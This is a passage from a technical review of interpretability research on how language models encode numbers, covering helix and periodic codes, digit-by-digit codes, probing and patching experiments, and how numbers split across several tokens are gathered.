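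In these interventions, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran a model on a sum with the wrong first number and, at that number's token, patched in the helix for the right one. They measured how much this raised the model's score for the right answer. For comparison, they also tried patching in the whole original vector, its nine main PCA components, or a polynomial fit with nine terms. The results below are for GPT-J, at whichever layer worked best.

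| Task | Whole vector | Helix | PCA | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

For addition, the helix had 86% of the effect of the whole vector. The circles without the line had 82%, so the line adds little. Removing the helix's dimensions from the residual stream did about as much damage as removing the entire vector. The helix also worked for numbers left out of the fit, while a helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no effect. Together, these results are strong evidence that GPT-J uses the circles to add numbers below 100.

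The evidence is weaker for the other tasks. In division by 5, the helix did no better than the polynomial, which has no waves, and the PCA components did better than both. The vectors presumably contain information about the number that the helix formula leaves out.

Angles are convenient for addition because adding two numbers means adding their angles. On a circle of period 10, 15 has an angle of 180° and 93 an angle of 108°. The total is 288°, the angle for 8, which is the last digit of 108. On a circle of period 100, their angles are 54° and 334.8°, which add up to 388.8°. Subtracting a full turn leaves 28.8°, the angle for both 8 and 108. Adding the period-100 angles carries the 1 from the units to the tens without a separate step, because each angle reflects the whole two-digit number, not just the tens digit.

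Kantamneni and Tegmark, who call this the Clock algorithm, traced it through GPT-J. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices of both numbers to the last token. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into scores for the possible answers. The researchers could not isolate the step that combines the angles. The helix for the sum also had a weaker effect in Llama than in the other two models.

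They also tested how well GPT-J could add using only a size code. They fitted a line to its representations of 0 to 99, with an R² of 0.997, and added numbers by adding their positions on the line. For sums below 100, this method was right less than 20% of the time, while GPT-J itself was right more than 80% of the time. The method's low accuracy is about what one would expect, because an R² of 0.997 over this range leaves a typical error of about 1.6. If the errors of the two numbers are independent, their sum is typically off by 2.2 and rounds to the right answer only about 18% of the time.

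Of GPT-J's wrong numerical answers, 46% were 10 too low and 28% were 10 too high. Kantamneni and Tegmark attribute these errors to the final step, from the helix to the answer. The scores for possible answers have a strong wave of period 10, so numbers 10 above and below the right one also get high scores. Sums whose last digits add up to 10 or more were not significantly more common among the answers that were 10 too low, as they should have been if missed carries were the cause.

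### Evidence from months and weekdays

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) reports much the same circles in Llama 3.1 8B on a different task, answering questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model first computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February, even though it represents months on a circle of twelve at the word "August".

They trained probes for every period up to 150 on ordinary sums of numbers from 1 to 100, and could reliably recover only periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. They then used these probes to change the angles in the middle of a question about months, weekdays or hours, and the model's answers shifted towards those that matched the new sum. This required scaling the waves up tenfold, so the model may also use other information about the sum.

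In the MLP at layer 18, 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the total, did most of the computation. Setting them to zero cut accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while setting all the other neurons in that MLP to zero cut it only to 86%. The neurons form separate groups, each of which writes to a circle of one period. When Feucht and colleagues disabled only the two neurons for period 2, the model gave more probability to numbers next to the right answer, which is good evidence that the short periods sharpen the result.

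Feucht and colleagues also observed the ambiguity that arises when a code lacks long periods. They copied the internal sum from a question about which month comes six months after August into an ordinary addition problem. The model then gave more probability to 14, as expected, but also to 114. In such experiments, it sometimes gave the higher probability to the number that was 100 too high. They suggest that the model doesn't represent the hundreds when it counts months because those sums are always small.

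These results only partly fit Zhou and colleagues' proposal that attention computes most of the remainders. In both GPT-J and Llama 3.1, MLPs also do much of the computation for short periods. One possible explanation is that attention heads in later layers pass on remainders that MLPs have already computed. Kantamneni and Tegmark found such heads in GPT-J.

### Exact values from embeddings

If models represent numbers as sums of waves, a probe built from waves should decode them more accurately than one that fits a straight line. Kadlčík and colleagues tested this on the input embeddings of the integers 0 to 999, in models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Their probe compresses an embedding to 100 values and compares these with a template for each integer. Every template is a weighted sum of the same sines and cosines, so the probe has a template even for integers absent from its training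 data.

The wave-based probe recovered the exact integer with near-perfect accuracy in almost every model, and it beat linear, logarithmic and binary probes. In the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, it misread only 0, 4, 977 and 999, an accuracy of 99.6%. An embedding can contain both a rough size and precise waves, as the helix does, so Kadlčík and colleagues go too far when they take this result to contradict the finding of Zhu and colleagues that models encode numbers along a line.

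OLMo 2 32B was the exception. Its embeddings show little of the wave pattern, and the wave probe did badly on them. Yet the model got only 0.05% of additions and 0.37% of subtractions wrong. So either a model can do accurate arithmetic on numbers below 1,000 without representing them as waves, or its later layers produce the waves from something else.

Kadlčík and colleagues then checked whether models make mistakes with the numbers that the probe misreads. They had models add numbers below 500 and subtract numbers below 1,000, and counted how many of the wrong answers involved at least one misread operand.

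| Model | Errors in addition | Of these, with a misread operand | Errors in subtraction | Of these, with a misread operand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 22.21% | 39.12% | 28.08% | 9.06% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 1.12% | 21.34% | 0.36% | 29.51% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 0.21% | 41.22% | 0.17% | 26.83% |
| Llama 3 1B | 2.58% | 4.61% | 1.42% | 0.39% |
| Llama 3 3B | 0.45% | 1.24% | 0.15% | 1.04% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.24% | 8.01% | 0.01% | 0.00% |

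The shares range from 0% to 41%, but they are hard to interpret unless we know what fraction of all problems contain a misread operand. In Llama 3 1B's addition problems, the only misread number that can occur is 4, which appears in 0.4% of the problems but 4.6% of the errors, more than eleven times as often as chance would predict. In subtraction, the misread numbers appear in about 0.6% of the problems and 0.4% of the errors, so there is no sign of a link between misreading and errors. The high shares for the OLMo models are harder to judge because the probe misread more numbers in those models, which would raise the shares even if misreading were unrelated to the errors.

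An intervention gives somewhat better evidence. Kadlčík and colleagues adjusted only the embeddings of the four misread numbers in Llama 3 1B, until the probe read them correctly. In additions that had one of these numbers as an operand or as the answer, the error rate fell from 17.6% to 13.0%, a reduction of 26%. In multiplications it fell from 8.5% to 7.7%. Badly encoded numbers thus seem to cause some errors, but most of the errors remained after the repair. The experiment also covered only four numbers in one small model, a scale that Kadlčík and colleagues themselves call anecdotal.

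### The same waves across models and layers

Štefánik and colleagues compared the input embeddings for numbers in eight models from the Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Phi 4 families. The 63 strongest frequencies were the same in all eight models, but this was not true of embeddings for other pieces of text. The researchers describe the wave structure as almost perfectly universal, but they report leaving out models above 30 billion parameters, which would exclude OLMo 2 32B, the one known exception.

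They then looked for the waves in deeper layers, using numbers in ordinary prose on topics such as medicine and cooking. Their new probe assigns one sine wave to each feature and learns the wave's frequency, height and starting point. Across six models, it usually recovered the exact number more than 90% of the time. Most of the poor results were in the first and last layers, where information about the number is spread over many more features.

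Probes trained on one middle layer also worked on most other layers. When Štefánik and colleagues trained a probe on all layers but one, it decoded numbers from the remaining layer with close to 100% accuracy, again except at the ends of the network. The waves therefore keep nearly the same form through most of the model, perhaps simply because the original representation of the number stays in the residual stream.

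Štefánik and colleagues also probed for the answers to arithmetic problems. In 26% of the multiplications that a model got wrong, the probe found the right answer in at least one layer. The model had apparently computed these answers but failed to write them. But the probe may have done some of the arithmetic itself, since the activations also contained the operands. This concern is more serious for division, because the model got only 6% of problems right, yet the probe found the right answer for 94% of the rest.

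Štefánik and colleagues corrected up to 30% of errors in multiplication and up to 42% in division by steering wrong calculations towards the wave pattern of the right answer. These are the best results across all layers, with the steering strength also chosen to give the best result in each case. More importantly, the method requires knowing the right answer beforehand. The experiment shows that later layers can use the waves, but not that the original waves were imprecise, because supplying the right answer would also help a model that had miscalculated and stored the wrong result precisely.

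In another test, they skipped the layers in which the internal result moved away from the wave pattern, without inserting the answer. Accuracy improved in four of six cases across multiplication and division. This suggests that some layers damage a result that earlier layers had represented well, though there were only six cases.

### Why the waves arise

Language models develop these circles without anyone designing them in. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, investigated where the circles come from and found two separate things to explain: the peaks in the Fourier transform at periods 2, 5 and 10, and whether a linear probe can read a number's remainder, such as its last digit, from the embedding.

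Fu and colleagues found the peaks in transformers, in other kinds of language model, in simple word embeddings that predate large models, and even in a plain count of how often each number occurs in the training text. The likely reason is that people write round numbers more often than others, so the counts rise and fall with a period of 10.

A Fourier peak in a model's number embeddings does not guarantee that a probe can read remainders from them. An LSTM, an older type of network, had a stronger peak at period 10 than a transformer trained on the same text, but a probe could not read the last digit from its embeddings any better than by guessing. The peak appeared because numbers with different last digits had different embeddings on average. But numbers with the same last digit varied so much in the same directions that the groups overlapped. A Fourier peak is therefore poor evidence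 that a model can use a periodic code, which weakens any study that relies on peaks without probes or interventions.

To find out what makes remainders readable, Fu and colleagues trained 300-million-parameter transformers on altered versions of the same text. They scored the probes on a scale where 0% is chance accuracy and 100% is perfect accuracy.

| Training text | Score for the last digit |
|---|---|
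| Unaltered | 85% |
| At most 8 numbers visible to one another | 77% |
| Only 64 tokens of context | 72% |
| No number can see another number | 45% |
| Only 2 tokens of context | 41% |
| Numbers swapped with those from other documents | 29% |
| Each number replaced at random, with the same overall frequencies | about 0% |

The peaks stayed the same in every version, including the last. Remainders are readable only if the training data shows which words numbers occur with and which other numbers appear nearby. In the models trained for the study, how readable the remainders were also depended on the architecture and on the algorithm that adjusts the weights.

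Training on arithmetic can also produce the circles, but only if the tokenizer splits the numbers. With three-digit tokens, a model adding two long numbers must add their last tokens and drop any multiple of 1,000, so 700 + 600 gives 300, with 1 to carry. This is addition on a circle of period 1,000, and models trained on sums of up to nine digits learned to represent remainders for 2, 5 and 10 almost perfectly. When every number fitted into one token, the sums did not wrap around, and the representations varied with the random starting point of training.

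The periods depend on the base in which numbers are written. In base 15, the models learned remainders after division by 3, 5 and 15. In base 16 they learned none, perhaps because 16, unlike 10 (2 × 5), is not the product of two smaller numbers with no common factor above 1.

The structure that number embeddings acquire from ordinary text is useful for arithmetic. Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) from scratch on addition, and it reached only 54% accuracy. When they gave it the number embeddings from a model already trained on text and kept them fixed, it reached 100% in all five runs.

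### Above 1,000

Nearly all of this evidence concerns numbers below 1,000, so it is unclear how far the results extend. Kantamneni and Tegmark used operands below 100, Zhou and colleagues used operands up to 260, and the wave probes of Kadlčík and colleagues covered only integers that have their own token. Even at 100, the main direction in GPT-J's activations has a sharp break, and Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that the model represents three-digit numbers in a different space. A table of embeddings for 0 to 999 also can't reveal a circle with a period of 10,000, because those numbers cover only a tenth of the circle.

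Codes designed by researchers show that a vector can in principle hold longer numbers. FoNE, an embedding by several of the researchers behind the GPT-2 XL study, encodes a whole number in a single token, using a set of circles. According to *Neural Isomorphic Fields* (2026), FoNE can hold up to half as many digits as the vector has coordinates, so 4,096 coordinates could hold 2,048 digits. Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, note that FoNE tolerates noise because it reads each digit from its own circle.

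They prove that addition stays simple in such a code, however long the numbers are, because each circle's angle for the sum depends only on the two numbers' angles on that circle. Multiplication has no equally simple rule, and a model generally has to combine angles from many circles of both factors to find one angle of the product. A periodic code could therefore hold two long numbers exactly and still make their product hard to compute.

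For models that learned their own codes, the main evidence about numbers above 1,000 comes from Fu and colleagues. They trained linear probes on a middle layer's representation of the last token in numbers up to 999,999. On the same scale as before, the probes for Llama 3 8B scored 99.1% for the last digit, 98.5% for the last two and 92.1% for the last three. The scores may fall because the representations are less precise, or because it is harder to train a probe to distinguish 1,000 remainders than 10. The probes also don't show that the remainders lie on circles, since they could score just as well on a model that stored each digit separately.

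## Numbers encoded digit by digit

A digit code stores each decimal digit of a number separately. In such a code, the vector for 347 would be

h(347) = c + hundreds(3) + tens(4) + units(7) + everything else

where hundreds(3), tens(4) and units(7) are vectors that each depend on a single digit. Changing 347 to 357 swaps tens(4) for tens(5) and leaves the rest alone.

The ten vectors for a place could point in ten unrelated directions, or they could lie on a circle, with the digit d at an angle of 36° × d. A units-digit circle is the same as a period-10 circle, because both depend only on the last digit. A digit code and a periodic code first differ at the tens place. A period-100 circle encodes the last two digits together, so 347 is at 47 × 3.6° = 169.2°. On the tens-digit circle, 347 is at 4 × 36° = 144°. From 340 to 349, the period-100 angle increases steadily from 144° to 176.4°, while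 the tens-digit angle stays at 144°. From 349 to 350, the period-100 angle increases by 3.6° and the tens-digit angle by 36°.

### Telling a digit code from a periodic code

The tens-digit circle and the period-100 circle are hard to tell apart in practice, because a wave of period 100 accounts for about 97% of the variation along a tens-digit circle. The period-100 angle is ahead of the tens-digit angle by up to 32.4°, depending on the units digit. A linear probe can rotate the period-100 circle back by the average lead, 16.2°, which leaves it at most 16.2° from the right tens digit. Since the digits are 36° apart, without noise the probe would pick the right one every time, even if the model didn't store digits separately.

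If noise typically shifts angles by 5°, reading the tens digit this way fails about 11% of the time, mostly for numbers that end in 0, 1, 8 or 9. On a true tens-digit circle, the failure rate is 0.03% and doesn't depend on the last digit.

Period 20 offers another test. For a number x with tens digit t and units digit u,

cos(2πx/20) = (−1)^t · cos(πu/10)

and the sine has the same form. A linear probe on a digit code can only add something that depends on t to something that depends on u, whereas here the two are multiplied. The best such probe would capture about 80% of the variance of the sine but only 2% of the variance of the cosine. Yet period 20 was among those that Feucht and colleagues could reliably recover with linear probes from Llama 3.1 8B's representation of a sum. That representation is therefore unlikely to be a pure digit code, although it may hold the digits as well.

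### Reading the digits with probes

The main evidence for a digit code comes from Levy and Geva. They gave Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B the numbers up to 2,000 as bare strings and saved the vector at the last token. For each digit place, they fitted a linear map from this vector to a point on a circle and converted the point's angle into a digit. They trained these maps on 1,800 numbers and tested them on the other 200. They then repeated the procedure with the numbers written in bases 2 to 14, 1,000 and 2,000.

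In base 10, the probes got every digit right for 91% of numbers in Llama and 92% in Mistral, averaged over all but the earliest layers. At Mistral's best layer, they decoded all 200 test numbers correctly. In other bases, their accuracy rarely exceeded 20%, though it was somewhat higher in base 5. In base 2,000, where a single digit, and so a single circle, has to represent the whole value, the probes were right less than 1% of the time. The base-10 probes also worked to some extent on number words, which were not in their training data. At Llama's best layer for this test, they correctly decoded 68.6% of the words from "zero" to "fifty".

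Levy and Geva conclude that models represent numbers digit by digit rather than by value. Reading each digit from its own circle recovers the exact number 91% of the time, compared with 1% when the whole value is read from a single circle with 2,000 positions. This gap is much weaker evidence for their conclusion than it looks, because the same noise can explain both scores. Neighbouring numbers are only 0.18° apart on the large circle, while neighbouring digits are 36° apart on a digit circle. If noise typically shifts every angle by about 8°, four digit circles would give 91% exact recovery and the single large circle would give 0.9%.

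The wave-based probes of Štefánik and colleagues, which combine many periods, usually recovered the exact value of numbers below 1,000. The base-10 result shows that the representation has decimal structure and contains far more than a number's rough size, but circles with periods of 10, 100 and 1,000 would also fit that result.

Mistral's perfect score is slight evidence that the model stores digits separately. On a period-1,000 circle, 399 and 400 are 0.36° apart, so a linear probe could read every hundreds digit correctly only if there were very little noise. But Mistral's tokenizer supplies the digits one at a time, so storing them separately would be less surprising in Mistral than in Llama.

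*Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) reports a similar pattern for results the model computes itself. In deeper layers, the vectors for answers to three-digit problems lie roughly on a circle, ordered by the answer's hundreds digit. This too could be a circle with a period of 1,000.

### Errors that change one digit

Levy and Geva first gave 5,000 sums of seven numbers, with totals below 1,000, to Llama 3 8B. Most of its wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100. For sums of four to eight numbers, about 80% of the wrong answers had only one wrong digit, and often it wasn't the units digit. GPT-4o made too few mistakes on such short sums to study, but when it added fifteen numbers, most of its wrong answers were also off by a multiple of 10.

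If the model added sizes along a line, noise would mostly produce near misses, such as 834 instead of 833. The errors are therefore good evidence against the idea that the model relies on a size code alone. But they don't show that it uses a digit code, because misreading long waves would also produce errors that are multiples of 10.

Carries are a third possible cause. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) separates errors where a wrong carry shifts a digit by exactly one from errors that scatter more widely. Levy and Geva's example, 132 + 238 + 324 + 139 = 833, illustrates both kinds. The wrong answer 823 could arise from carrying 1 instead of 2 out of the units column. In the wrong answer 633, the hundreds digit is too low by 2, which a missed carry can't explain because the carry into that column is only 1.

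In a second task, which involves no carries, Levy and Geva asked Llama which of two numbers was larger, using pairs below 1,000 that differed in a single digit. Llama was right 94% of the time when the units differed, 97% when the tens did and 92% when the hundreds did. If it compared the numbers' overall sizes, it should rank 121 and 171 much more accurately than 171 and 172. It seems more likely that Llama compares the digits, at least for numbers this similar.

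### Flipping a digit

To test whether Llama uses the circles, Levy and Geva gave it prompts of the form "375 + 0 =" and changed the vector for 375 at layer 3. They reversed the sign of the vector's components along the two directions of one digit's probe. This rotates that digit's circle by half a turn and should add 5 to the digit, dropping any carry. Changing the tens digit of 375 this way should make the model answer 325. They did this for every number from 0 to 999 and for each digit.

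| Digit flipped | Exact intended answer | Close to the intended answer |
|---|---|---|
| Hundreds | 15% | 47% |
| Tens | 10% | 50% |
| Units | 15% | 50% |

An answer counted as close if it was off by at most about one step of the flipped digit. Replacing the number at random would give the exact answer 0.1% of the time, and a comparable intervention on the size direction did so less than 1% of the time. So the circles clearly affect the output, even though the model usually didn't give the exact answer. Levy and Geva had to multiply the flipped components by 19, the largest factor at which the model still answered with a number. Other copies of the number may have counteracted the change.

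This intervention can't distinguish the codes either, because half a turn changes 75 to 25 on both a period-100 circle and a tens-digit circle. A smaller turn, such as 18°, would be more informative, because it would add 5 to the number on a period-100 circle but leave a tens-digit circle halfway between two digits.

Models don't use decimal circles in every numerical task. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) studied several open models on a counting task. The last digit of the count became partly readable in the second half of each network, and period-10 waves were readable at the last position tested in every model. But rotating the period-10 circle changed at most 6 of 180 answers per model, and never to the intended number. Except for a digit subspace in a Gemma model, the periodic and digit features were present alongside the count but didn't affect the answer.

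### Whether digit codes resist noise

Levy and Geva suggest that models encode numbers as separate digits because this encoding withstands noise. If a model stores 120 as a position on a line, an error of 1% can turn it into 121. If it stores the digits 1, 2 and 0 separately, an error of 1% in each is too small to change any of them. A later layer could then restore the exact number by rounding each digit.

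The comparison is not quite fair, since 1% of 120 is a distance along a line and the noise on a digit circle is an angle. A fairer version gives each code noise equal to 1% of its range. On a line from 0 to 999, that is about 10, which would almost always make the last digit wrong. On a digit circle, it is 3.6°, a fifth of the way to the boundary with the next digit. The argument therefore still holds, although the digit code needs three circles and the size code needs only one line. Levy and Geva offer no evidence on whether language models round their digits between layers.

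A periodic code with circles for 10, 100 and 1,000 has much the same protection, but the model needs the units digit before it can reliably read the tens digit from the period-100 circle. With a digit code, it can read any digit without the others, which is useful for a model that writes the leading digit first.

How often a number with many digits can be recovered exactly depends on how strong each digit's signal is. If every circle has about 8° of noise, the amount that would explain Levy and Geva's 91%, each digit is wrong 2.3% of the time. If every added digit gets a circle as large as the others, exact recovery falls slowly, to 83% for eight digits and 62% for twenty.

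But a vector of limited length may have to divide its signal among the digits. If the digits share it equally, each circle's radius is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of digits, so the same noise causes larger errors in the angles. Going from four digits to eight raises the angular noise to about 11° and cuts the chance of reading the whole number correctly to 40%. With twenty digits, the angular noise is nearly 18°, each digit is wrong about 31% of the time, and the chance of reading the whole number correctly is less than one in a thousand. Real models probably fall between these two cases, but Levy and Geva's data, which stop at 2,000, don't show where.

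A digit code's mistakes are rarer but can be much larger, because noise is as likely to change the first digit as the last.

An experiment in *Neural Isomorphic Fields* shows one practical advantage of separate digits. The paper gave a small transformer numbers in different codes and tested it on operands longer than those in training. At 16 digits, accuracy was 98.5% with separate digits and 95.0% with circles for the whole value. At 20 digits, separate digits gave 89.0%. The circles gave 88.5% when the angles were computed exactly, but 0% when they came from a standard 64-bit floating-point number, which can't hold most integers that long exactly. The angle on a long-period circle depends on all the lower digits, so any imprecision in the value makes it inaccurate. This was a single run with 200 problems per length, and researchers had supplied the codes.

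### Separate neurons for units, tens and hundreds

A model that stores digits separately may not calculate with them separately. In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues looked for neurons that handle one column of a calculation. They used three-digit additions and subtractions without carries, such as 347 + 231 = 578, in models that write the whole answer as one token. For each MLP neuron, they measured how well its activation distinguished the possible digit pairs in a column, such as 7 + 1 in the units. They then grouped the neurons that scored above a threshold for that column.

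They then tested the groups by swapping activations between problems. If the units group computes the units, copying its activations from 261 + 512 = 773 into 347 + 231 should change the answer from 578 to 573. The table shows how often the model's answer to an addition changed in exactly this way.

| Model | Units | Tens | Hundreds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 51% | 33% | 68.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 24% | 15% | 33.5% |
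| OLMo 2 7B | 44% | 54% | 51.5% |

Changes to the wrong column alone were rare in the Llama models, but the separation is far from clean. In Llama 3 8B, the three groups covered about 60% of the MLP neurons in the layers tested, and the reported figures are for whichever threshold worked best. Answers that don't combine the digits of the two results also received 25 to 30 percentage points of the probability reported in the paper.

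Baeumel and colleagues came closer than Levy and Geva to distinguishing a digit code from waves. They copied the units group from a problem that has a carry, such as 347 + 415 = 762, into 347 + 231 = 578. With a digit code, the answer should become 572. With waves, the period-100 circle would still point near 78 while the period-10 circle pointed to 2, and the nearest number ending in 2 is 582. Over random problems of this kind, waves would favour each outcome about half the time. The probability of answers like 572 rose much more than the probability of answers like 582, which favours separate digits. This also suggests that Llama works out the carry somewhere other than in the units group.

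But the swap covered about ten layers, so it may have caught a late stage at which the model had already converted waves into digits. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) slightly supports this order in Llama 3.1 8B. Its example neuron for the tens digit of a sum is at layer 28, well after layer 18, where Feucht and colleagues found the addition with waves. *Parasite Features* (2026) gives a broader reason for caution, arguing that an intervention can change the answer through a spurious pathway. Its examples include a feature for the carry in two-digit addition that had looked genuine in an earlier benchmark.

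Gemma 2 9B, which writes one digit at a time, behaves differently. When it is about to write the first digit, its hundreds group contains 70–90% of the neurons in each layer, its tens group is large in only a few layers, and it has no units group. At that point, it apparently computes only the first digit and some information about the second.

### Numbers as strings

Digits also affect which numbers a model treats as similar. Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025), in *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, asked six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to rate the similarity of every pair of numbers from 0 to 999. They compared the ratings with a logarithmic distance between the values and with edit distance, the fewest single-character changes that turn one string into the other. The edit distance between 100 and 200 is one.

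On average, logarithmic distance alone explained 61% of the variance in the ratings, edit distance alone explained 21%, and the two together explained 73%. Context changed the balance between them, but both still contributed. Writing the numbers as int(347), which marks them as integers in programming languages, lowered edit distance's share to 16%. Writing them as str(347), which marks them as text, raised it to 31%.

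Marjieh and colleagues also found both logarithmic distance and edit distance represented inside Llama 3.1 8B. They trained one linear probe to predict each distance from the model's activations at the end of the prompt. The predictions had a correlation of 0.92 with the actual logarithmic distance and 0.65 with the actual edit distance. Each probe's predictions also correlated with the other distance, so the two were not fully separate.

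The mixture can cause wrong choices. In one test, models had to choose which of two test tubes, at 685 and 791 parts per million, was closer to a target concentration of 785. Llama 3.1 8B wrongly chose the tube with more matching digits, like 685 here, in 37% of three-digit cases and 47% of five-digit cases. The 70B model's error rate rose from 11% to 19%, and GPT-4o's from 0.02% to 0.41%. The wrong option matched four digits out of five in the longer numbers, compared with two out of three in the shorter ones, so a stronger influence from matching digits would explain the increase.

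*Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (2026) found the same tendency in newer models that turn a text into a single vector for search. The similarity between their vectors for two numbers followed the numbers' similarity as strings more closely than their numerical distance.

A digit code would produce string similarity, but a periodic code would also produce some, because 685 and 785 fall at the same point on every circle whose period divides 100. A model may also compare the tokens directly, without using any special code for numbers.

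### How the codes coexist

The residual stream can hold all three codes at once, and the codes overlap. For example, a neuron that responds to even results can be described as part of a period-2 wave or as part of the units group.

For addition, digit circles may be almost as useful as whole-value circles. *Manifold Pretraining Engineering* (Hong, Ma and Zhao, 2026) added a training objective that pushes a model's representations of numbers towards a chosen shape. In small models trained from scratch, accuracy on new additions, averaged over training, was 88.2% with a helix and 84.9% with one circle per digit. In fine-tuned OLMo 2 models, the helix raised accuracy by 10 to 30 percentage points, while a code that gave each digit an unrelated direction raised it by only 3 to 10. The circular arrangement seems to matter more than whether a circle holds one digit or the whole value, though the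 two experiments used different models and training. The helix made multiplication worse, so the same code may not suit every operation.

The codes make different predictions about longer numbers.

| Code | Digits that stay reliable | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Size, with an error of about 1% | Roughly the first two, at any length | Small relative to the number |
| Periodic | The last ones, up to the longest period | A multiple of a power of ten |
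| Digit | All places about equally, but the chance of at least one error rises with length | One wrong digit, anywhere in the number |

For 47,382,915, a size code accurate to 1% would give roughly the leading 47, and circles with periods up to 1,000 would give the final 915, but neither would give the 382 in between. A model that relied on these two codes alone would therefore lose the middle digits first, and more of them as numbers grew. A digit code leaves no such gap unless the middle places are noisier than the others.

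## Numbers that span several tokens

Llama 3 splits 47382915 into the tokens 473, 829 and 15, while Mistral 7B splits it into eight single digits. A model can use attention to gather the information from these tokens into the vector at the last one, so that a single vector holds the whole number. Alternatively, it can leave the information at each token's position and retrieve it when needed.

A model can fail to gather a long number into the vector at its last token and still keep the separate pieces intact. Information flows only forward in a transformer, so the digits that follow 473 can't alter the vector at its position, however many there are. The vector at the last token, by contrast, has to hold more as the number grows. A probe on that vector measures how much of the number the model has gathered there, so a poor result means that the model lacks precision only if its calculation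 depends on the gathered copy.

### What the last token holds

Štefánik and colleagues tested directly whether a model combines all the chunks of a number at its last token. They replaced the numbers in BBC news text with numbers between 10^3 and 10^18 and ran the text through Llama 3.2 1B, which splits such numbers into two to six tokens. They then trained sinusoidal probes to read every chunk of a number from the vector at its last token.

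The probes recovered the immediately preceding chunk with 99% accuracy. Accuracy dropped quickly for numbers longer than three tokens and was close to zero for the fifth preceding token. Only the longest numbers, which have six tokens, have a fifth preceding token, and it holds their three leading digits. The probes could therefore rarely recover those digits from the last token.

The last token might still encode the number's approximate size, since the test counted only exact matches. An estimate of the size that is typically off by 5% would give the right three-digit chunk only about 2% of the time. A model that encoded the approximate size and the last few chunks would have the least information about the middle of a very long number.

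The setting may also understate how well Llama can gather digits across tokens. News articles rarely contain eighteen-digit numbers, and the word after such a number rarely depends on its leading digits, so carrying them forward would seldom help Llama predict that word. Llama might gather more in an arithmetic prompt. The result also comes from a single model with one billion parameters.

Štefánik and colleagues repeated the test with TunedLens, a general-purpose tool for reading activations, and got quite different results. TunedLens could not recover number chunks from more than two tokens back, and its accuracy was about 50% at best. Yet it could sometimes recover ordinary words from five tokens back. Taken alone, these results would suggest that the model retains words for longer than numbers.

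The figures differ because TunedLens is suited to information that is about to become output. For each layer, it learns a linear map from the activations to the scores the model will eventually give to possible next tokens. An earlier chunk of a number is usually not what the model is about to write, so the model may well store it in a form that this map misses. The sinusoidal probes are designed to detect the waves in which the model encodes numbers. Both tools give lower bounds, so the higher figure is closer to the true value.

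The result for words also suggests that the chunks may be gathered because attention carries forward recent tokens of any kind, and not because the model uses them to work out the number's value.

The probes that Fu and colleagues trained on numbers up to 999,999 provide hardly any evidence of gathering. Fu and colleagues argue that the model must carry information across tokens, because the last token alone doesn't determine the number. But Llama splits a six-digit number into two tokens of three digits each, so the last token already contains the last three digits. If the numbers were evenly spread, 90% of them had six digits, and a probe that saw only the last token would get the last three digits right about 91% of the time. The probes scored 92.1% on Llama 3 8B and 88.4% on Llama 3.2 1B.

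The 98.1% score for GPT-2, which has only 124 million parameters, is somewhat better evidence because GPT-2's tokenizer splits numbers less regularly and sometimes leaves fewer than three digits in the last token. But the missing digits are still only one or two tokens away.

### The running value

When a model uses one token per digit, a probe can estimate the value of the digits read so far at each position. Zhu and colleagues did this for eight-digit numbers in Llama 2 and Mistral 7B. In 12345678, for instance, they probed for 12 at the digit 2 and for 123 at the digit 3. The probes could recover the value at every position, and R² and mean squared error stayed roughly stable as the sequence got longer. But the share of estimates within 1% of the true value fell significantly, with a smaller drop in Mistral than in Llama 2.

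These findings are compatible because errors of this size barely lower R². The base-2 logarithms of random numbers of the same length have a standard deviation of about 0.85 bits. Suppose the probe's errors follow a bell curve.

| Typical error | R² | Readings within 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 bits (about 3.5%) | 0.997 | 23% |
| 0.1 bits (about 7%) | 0.986 | 11% |

Doubling the error halves the share of close readings but lowers R² by only about 0.01, a drop that would be hard to see on a graph.

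A logarithmic code with constant noise would have the same relative error at every length, so it would not produce this decline. Part of the decline may be trivial, because a one-digit sequence has only nine or ten possible values and a probe can easily learn them all.

Reading a number to within 1% requires roughly its first three digits, however long the number is. Each later position is further from those digits. If the share of readings within 1% kept falling after the third digit, the leading digits must have become harder to read from later positions, much as they did in Llama 3.2 1B.

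A linear probe for a number's logarithm may give the wrong value even if the vector stores each digit separately and exactly. Changing the last digit from 0 to 9 raises the logarithm by 0.93 bits when 10 becomes 19, but by only 0.14 bits when 90 becomes 99. A linear probe has to add the same amount in both cases.

Zhu and colleagues suggest that this decline may be linked to the models' accuracy at addition, which fell sharply at six digits, especially in Llama 2. Mistral lost less precision and also added more accurately. This is weak evidence that one causes the other, because it comes from only three models, two of them from the same family.

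### Where the model takes its digits from

Zhu and colleagues' patching experiment also tests whether Mistral 7B relies on the running value when it adds. While the model processed 5678 + 1234, they replaced the vector at each digit in turn with the corresponding vector from its run on 9999 + 1234.

| Vector replaced | Model's answer | Sum that gives this answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6912 | 5678 + 1234 |
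| At the 5 | 10912 | 9678 + 1234 |
| At the 6 | 7212 | 5978 + 1234 |
| At the 7 | 6932 | 5698 + 1234 |
| At the 8 | 6913 | 5679 + 1234 |
| Whole number | 11233 | 9999 + 1234 |

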